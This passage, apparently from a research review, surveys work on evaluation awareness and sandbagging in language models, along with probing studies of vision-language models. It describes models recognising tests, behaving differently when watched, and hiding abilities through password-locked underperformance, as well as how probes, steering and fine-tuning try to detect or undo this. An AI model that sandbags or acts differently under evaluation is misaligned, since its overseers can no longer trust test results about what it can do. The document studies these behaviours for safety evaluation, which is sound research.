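A model can also fail because it has a strong prior about the answer. In Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues' study, when Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five overlapping circles, it answered "5" 99.7% of the time. The circles were arranged like the Olympic logo, which has five. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports a similar problem with classic visual illusions, where many models gave the same answer even after the picture was edited to change the correct one.

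*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) looks for the point at which the model's expectation overrides what the image shows. It uses 197 pairs of images, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs, and asks the same question about both images in each pair. Qwen2.5-VL 3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for the edited image as for the ordinary one.

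At each layer, a small non-linear probe learned to read a count from 1 to 9 from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The probes were trained on a different dataset of ordinary photographs, so they couldn't have learned which images had been edited or the correct answers for them. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the expected count, the probe at some intermediate layer assigned a probability of more than 50% to the true count. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 62.5%. Later layers favoured the expected count.

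This control is much stronger than in most earlier studies, but the probes had many layers in which to reach a probability of 50%. It would help to know how often they also gave that probability to a count that was neither true nor expected.

Zhou and colleagues also tested which layers influence the answer. They ran the model on the ordinary image but replaced one layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt with the corresponding state from the edited image. Then they measured how much this changed the logit margin between the true count for the edited image and the expected count.

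Replacing the state in early and middle layers had little effect. The average change was 0.067 after layer 26, 0.223 after layer 27 and 0.301 after the last layer. Layer 27 accounts for about half of the total effect, and nearly all of that comes from its attention step, which copies information from other positions. Even the total effect is small, since a change of 0.301 multiplies the odds of the true count over the expected one by only e^0.301, or about 1.35.

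The small effect of earlier layers doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information there, because the image positions still held information about the ordinary ostrich after the replacement, and later layers could read it again. The experiment does show that a count can be decodable at the end of the prompt but have little influence on the answer.

Blurring images gives less direct evidence. On a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a photograph, Zhou and colleagues found that about half of Qwen2.5-VL 3B's answers stayed the same through seven levels of blur, and 93.3% of these were correct. But a model that used the detail in the sharp images could also give many stable, correct answers. If it answered "no" whenever an image was too blurred to make out, all its original "no" answers would stay the same, and most would be correct.

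Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, adds a probe to this kind of test. In six open models, a probe on the image encoder could tell blurred from sharp images 72% to 79% of the time, while blurring changed the most likely first token of the answer in only 2% to 11% of cases. Guessing would give the probe 50%, though, and Zhang had chosen these images because blurring them barely changed one model's output. Detecting blur is also easier than answering a question about the image.

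### Models that outsiders can't probe

In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the answers of open models and commercial ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but could probe only the open ones. Each model had to turn a grid of coloured squares into a table of numbers using, for example, 0 for white, 1 for red and 2 for blue. With three colours, guessing gets about 33% of the squares right.

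| Grid | GPT-5.2, whole grid correct | GPT-5.2, squares correct | Gemini 3 Pro, whole grid correct | Gemini 3 Pro, squares correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 97.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 12 × 12 | 94.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 20 × 20 | 0.0% | 64.4% | 47.3% | 84.3% |
| 32 × 32 | 0.0% | 34.1% | 0.0% | 35.0% |

Both did much better than open models with 8 billion weights, which got only about 35% of the squares right on 12 × 12 grids. The results for the largest grids are less reliable. A 32 × 32 table has 1,024 numbers and about as many commas, so the test's limit of 2,048 tokens may have cut some answers short. Both companies have released newer models since this test in April 2026, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

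The probes on the open models' encoders got every square right on 32 × 32 grids. They were trained on 8,000 labelled grids and classified each square on its own, using the features at its location. The prompted models also had to track their position in the grid while writing hundreds of numbers. The open models' accuracy generally fell towards the right and bottom of the grid, perhaps because they lost track of their position. GPT-5.2's errors on 20 × 20 grids formed horizontal stripes. Asking for one square at a time would be a fairer comparison with the probes and would also work on commercial models.

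GPT-5.2 may not fail for the same reason as the open models, since even two open families differ. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 32-billion-weight model gave much better answers than the 8-billion one, although both use the same type of encoder. In the InternVL3.5 family, the largest model has a better encoder than a smaller model, as measured by the probe, but got fewer squares right on 12 × 12 grids (39.6% against 46.2%). A commercial model's errors could come from its encoder, its language model or the connection between them, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

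## What can be learned from a model that may not answer at its best?

A model may perform below its ability on a prompted test, or behave differently in the test than in ordinary use. Researchers have built probes to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, but the results depend heavily on the prompts used to build the probes. Fine-tuning on a few correct examples is a more reliable way to bring out an ability that prompting missed, though it can also teach the model something new.

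### When a test changes the answers

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well with the evaluator's prompts, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't, because the prompt then supplies the ability.

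A model may fail to show an ability it has because the prompt is poorly worded. It may also recognise a test and respond differently than it would to a user, or it may have been trained to do badly under certain conditions. When a model hides what it can do, researchers call it sandbagging.

Developers already have trouble with models that recognise when they are being tested. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities for blackmail and other crimes. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, and the company explained that its behaviour might not represent what it would do in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for a similar reason.

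It is harder to show that recognising a test changes what a model does. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, but telling them that the situation was real also lowered it, to 12.2%. If models behaved better only when they expected a test, telling them that the situation was real should not have reduced compliance. Both statements may simply have made the models more cautious.

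### Building a probe for test awareness

An evaluator can ask a model whether it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses a pool of 20 closed questions about whether a transcript comes from an evaluation or from real use, and its score is the share of "evaluation" answers. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, object that such questions may themselves suggest testing to the model, so they look in its hidden states for information about whether it is being tested.

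Their method collects the hidden states h at one layer for two contrasting sets of inputs, one that suggests a test and one that suggests ordinary use, or deployment. It then subtracts the averages:

v = mean(h_test) − mean(h_deployment).

The score of a new prompt is v·h, which is higher for more test-like prompts. Unlike the weights of an ordinary linear probe, v comes directly from the two averages.

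Nguyen and colleagues built such directions from six contrasting datasets at each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest dataset contrasts "Yes" and "No" answers to a question about being in an evaluation. They scored the directions on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), labeled "testing" or "deployment". The best layer for each dataset had an AUC between 0.642 and 0.829. The simplest dataset reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for prompt length. These scores are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best layers using the same prompts, and the dataset that reached 0.829 came from SAD.

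Heidari and colleagues derived directions from 16 pairs of short prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. They tested these directions on real user requests and an honesty benchmark. In all six open models, the best layer had an AUC above 0.7.

### Do probes find more than asking does?

Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations, and 24 did better than guessing. The best, Qwen3 14B, had an AUC of 0.714, while people had scored 0.819 on the same kind of task. Probes scored up to 0.860, and they conclude that nearly all the models encode more about testing than they express. But they scored the probes on SAD and the models' answers on transcripts, so part of the gap may come from the different datasets.

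Heidari and colleagues compared probe scores with what models wrote without being asked about the test. Each model answered 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark three times, and another model checked the answers for signs that the model who wrote them knew about the test. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The rank correlation between its judgments and the probe scores was below 0.19 at every layer.

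A low correlation is partly inevitable when such remarks are rare. If a share p of the answers contains one, the rank correlation can't exceed √(3p(1 − p)), or about 0.38 for p = 5%, even if the probe ranks all those answers first. The comparison with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, random directions correlated with the remarks at least as well as the probe did.

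Remarks about being tested are also an imperfect measure. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model commented about 30% more often on being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them.

### Model size, training and layer

Several studies have examined whether larger models are more aware of tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied a method much like that of Nguyen and colleagues to 15 models and found a correlation of 0.60 between model size and probe score. When Nayan and colleagues asked models directly, a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to the AUC, while instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17.

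Pretraining alone seems to produce some signal. Heidari and colleagues probed two Olmo 3 models at successive stages of training and could separate tests from user requests before any instruction tuning. The first round of tuning strengthened the signal, and later rounds barely changed its direction.

The best layer to probe varies. It was layer 23 or 24 of 80 for Nguyen and colleagues' four best datasets, and typically just before the middle in Nayan and colleagues' models. In a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model studied by Heidari and colleagues, the probe's AUC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to 0.5 after that. Early layers stay close to the words of the prompt, so the probe may have detected the prompt's wording.

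### Tests look different from conversations

Most benchmark questions have a rigid layout, and most user requests don't. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated layout from purpose by having a language model rewrite user requests as exam questions. As test items without an exam layout, Devbunova used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. The table shows how often probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified each type of prompt as an evaluation:

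| Prompts | Probe trained on the first and last types | Probe trained on all four types |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions from benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise exam layout. Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the real distinction, but it could also have learned to recognise each source. For instance, the rewritten requests all came from one language model and may share its style. A better test would use prompts from sources that were not in the probe's training data.

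### One method, 36 pairs of prompts

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the wording of the contrasting prompts matters. Noël wrote six introductions that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same tasks after each introduction. Two probe directions from the same pair, built on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Unrelated directions would have a cosine near 0, so the pairs have something in common. But this common part accounted for 27% of the variation in direction, and nearly all the rest depended on the wording of one introduction or the other.

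The choice of pair can also reverse a conclusion about model size. The table shows scores on SAD for four Qwen2.5 models. Each score is the largest distance of the AUC from 0.5 at any layer. Every row uses the same introduction announcing a test.

| Introduction describing ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
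| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who tried only the first introduction would conclude that awareness grows with model size, but trying only the last would lead to the opposite conclusion. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each pair gave similar slopes on separate halves of the test prompts. Correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families.

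Noël calculates how reliably such scores can rank models. With k pairs of introductions and n sets of tasks, the reliability is

R = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_r/(kn)).

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw and σ²_mi measure how differently the models respond to particular introductions and tasks, and σ²_r is the remaining variance. An R of 1 would mean a perfectly repeatable ranking. With one pair, R is 0.018, and unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited pairs would raise it to 0.54. If the models differed as much as published scores suggest, about nine pairs would be enough to reach the conventional standard of 0.80.

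SAD is also a weak test. A classifier that used only word counts separated its "testing" prompts from its "deployment" prompts with an AUC of 0.993, because the first are multiple-choice questions and the second are real user requests. This weakens another finding by Nayan and colleagues, that a probe trained on SAD kept an AUC of at least 0.98 on reworded prompts while one model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. The probe may have relied on cues that the rewording left in place.

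A single pair of prompts can't show that one model is more aware of being tested than another, and a high score on SAD is weak evidence that a model knows it is in a test. Claims about the best layer are also doubtful, since choosing a different sample of test prompts typically moved that layer across about a quarter of the network. Noël doesn't conclude that models are unaware of being tested, though, and the earlier correlation of 0.60 with size falls only to 0.56 after one correction.

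### Does the model use this information?

Researchers can test whether a direction affects behaviour by steering, which means adding the direction to the model's hidden states while it answers. Llama 3.1 8B complied with more harmful requests when Nayan and colleagues steered it towards "evaluation", and with fewer when they steered it towards "deployment". The success rate changed by up to 7.5 percentage points, and random directions had no such effect.

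Anthropic reported the opposite pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing the model's representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. One reading is that the model would behave worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic also offers another reading, that wondering about a test is part of how the model recognises misuse and would help it do so in real use too. The steering results show that these directions can influence behaviour, but not that they represent a belief about being tested.

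### Fine-tuning to recover a withheld ability

Another prompt can often undo much of the effect of prompting a model to do badly. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to underperform on questions about hazardous subjects, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a note that the model was in real use recovered 83% of the loss, while steering with their probe directions recovered less than 5%.

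Underperformance that comes from training can be harder to undo with prompts, so evaluators have returned to fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this approach on models whose hidden ability was known. They trained the models to solve problems well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the models on correct solutions to prompts without the password and checked how much of the hidden performance returned.

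For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single solution was often enough to recover most of the model's performance. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is only a letter. Fine-tuning on one group of problems also restored performance on others. It worked less well when many of the example solutions were wrong, which could be a serious limitation for tasks that people can't solve themselves.

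Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, trying to find those two with transcripts, prompts and probes, classified only one of the five models correctly. Various prompts raised the scores of normal models as much as those of the underperforming ones. Probes for deception gave high scores to Cedar, one of the underperforming models, but they also responded to harmless quirks of style.

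The team then fine-tuned the models on one correct solution per task, which raised Cedar's performance above the level it reached with the password. They ran out of time to try this on the one task where Oak underperformed, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it worked there too. Even so, the team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because the same training also improved normal models.

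Models that learned to underperform in some other way might not respond as easily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring found no sandbagging. This is only weak evidence that there was none, since the team in the game found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

### Did fine-tuning teach the ability?

A higscore after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. On one task, Oak's score rose 13 percentage points with its password, but about 35 points after training on one solution. The ability that the password unlocked can't explain the other roughly 22 points. In tic-tac-toe, even normal models reached almost 100% after seeing one winning game, because the opponent always played the same way and the models only had to repeat the moves.

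Taylor and colleagues looked for ways to tell the two apart. They gave the same training to a model they knew was normal, and it gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems, so a gain of that size is not evidence of withholding. They also checked whether training on one task improved others, as it might if it removed a general tendency to underperform. Cedar improved on other tasks, but so did the normal model. Oak, which was withholding an ability on just one task, did not improve on others.

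A more general argument is based on how much information the examples contain. An answer to a question with four options carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 500 answers carry at most 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text. That is far too little to teach the contents of a broad exam, so a large gain from those answers must come mostly from what the model already knew. The argument is weaker for long written solutions, which can contain a whole method. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a formal measure, based on description length, of whether fine-tuning brings out a latent ability or adds a new one.

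How quickly a model learns a fact can also be a clue to whether it already had some knowledge of it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on medical terms and their database identifiers. Among the terms for which the model already had some latent knowledge, it learned faster when it had more. But some new facts may also be easy to learn, so speed can't show whether the model already had knowledge of a particular fact.

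*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) examines whether training makes behaviours that were already within reach more likely or adds new ones. According to the paper, fine-tuning on good demonstrations can do either. What counts as within reach depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. A model that solves a problem on average once in 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts, but only a 1% chance in ten. If training then makes it succeed every time, an evaluator who had sampled ten answers before training would probably call the ability new, while one who had sampled 1,000 would probably have seen it already.

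When fine-tuning on a few examples brings out an ability, whether the model already had it may matter less for judging risk, because anyone who can fine-tune the model can use the ability either way. It matters more for judging whether the model was withholding the ability, because someone could wrongly accuse the model of hiding what it had only just learned from the examples.
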